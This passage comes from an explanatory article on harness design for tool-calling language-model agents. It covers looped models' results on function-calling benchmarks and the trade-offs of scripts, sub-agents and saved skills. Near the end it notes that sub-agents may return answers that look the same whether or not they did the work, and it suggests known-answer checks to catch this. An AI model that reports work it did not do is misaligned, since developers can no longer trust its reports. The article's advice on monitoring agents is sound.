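Popescu and colleagues also compared models that differed mainly in whether they looped. Other researchers had converted two ordinary models, OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, into looped ones by making some of their middle layers repeat. After identical fine-tuning, and with eight passes, the looped Llama scored 32.9% on BFCL against 21.4% for the original, and the looped OLMo scored 41.8% against 39.1%. Most of OLMo's gain came from tasks that needed several calls to one function, where its score rose from 14.5% to 26.5%. It got slightly worse on single-call tasks with one available tool. No BFCL task in this test has calls that depend on each other, so the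 gains there come from keeping several requests apart. On NESTFUL, the converted Llama stayed far behind Ouro.

The best evidence that looping matters for dependent calls comes from changing only the number of passes. On 500 NESTFUL tasks, the win rates of both Ouro models and the converted Llama rose as they made more passes. In one example, Ouro-1.4B had to turn a list of numbers into text and then tidy the text. With one pass, it called a tool that did not exist and left out the second call. With two, it wrote both calls but invented the first tool's name, and with three it got the plan right. The models were trained with several passes, so running them with only one puts them at some disadvantage, but differences in data or output format can't explain the effect. All these tests are single-turn, so they don't show whether loops help an agent that makes one call at a time and reads each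 intermediate value as text.

### Choosing a method

A developer can quickly check whether the harness is the problem by running the same single calls, familiar chains and held-out chains twice, once as ordinary calls and once as code. If code raises the scores on familiar and held-out chains by the same amount, it is reducing the errors that accumulate along a chain. If held-out chains gain more, passing values between calls was part of the model's difficulty with new combinations. If single calls also improve, this suggests that the output format was part of the problem.

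Ordinary calls suit short chains in which each result may change the plan. Code is better for long chains with well-structured results and for loops over many items. Sub-agents are worth using when the text is long and code can't make the judgement. Saved skills make sense for a workflow the agent repeats every day. A looped model is an option only for someone who can choose or train the model, and the looped models tested here are small.

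Each method also hides information that an ordinary log would show. In the agent loop, the model reads every result, though it often misses a false one. A script can pass a false temperature into the converter, and the model sees only the final number. A script can also email 30 guests before anyone notices that it took the dates from the wrong record. Scripts should therefore check values as they go, for example by stopping if a temperature is above 60°C, and should end before any step that the agent can't undo. The harness needs to record the calls inside each script so that testers can find the first broken link.

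A model that can run any program can also do more damage than one with a fixed list of tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* recommends giving an agent an unrestricted shell only where the developer can isolate what it runs, and having the agent call tools from code where rules limit it to approved actions.

A sub-agent's reply looks the same whether or not the sub-agent did the work, as the 12 and 1 in the OOLONG runs show. A developer can include a few items with known answers in each batch and reject the batch if the sub-agent gets those wrong. Sub-agents can also be expensive. Before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B in the RLM harness made an average of 697 sub-agent calls per task on the eight harder benchmarks. It scored 15.3, while the same model scored 22.6 with the whole text in its prompt. Saved skills need retesting whenever a tool changes its output, and the SkillCraft results suggest keeping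 them flat.

Training on JSON calls alone gives a model no practice in writing scripts or handing work to sub-agents. Instructing RLM-27B to hand over tasks made it perform worse until it had trained on examples. Developers should therefore choose a harness before collecting training chains, and record the chains in the form that the harness will use.
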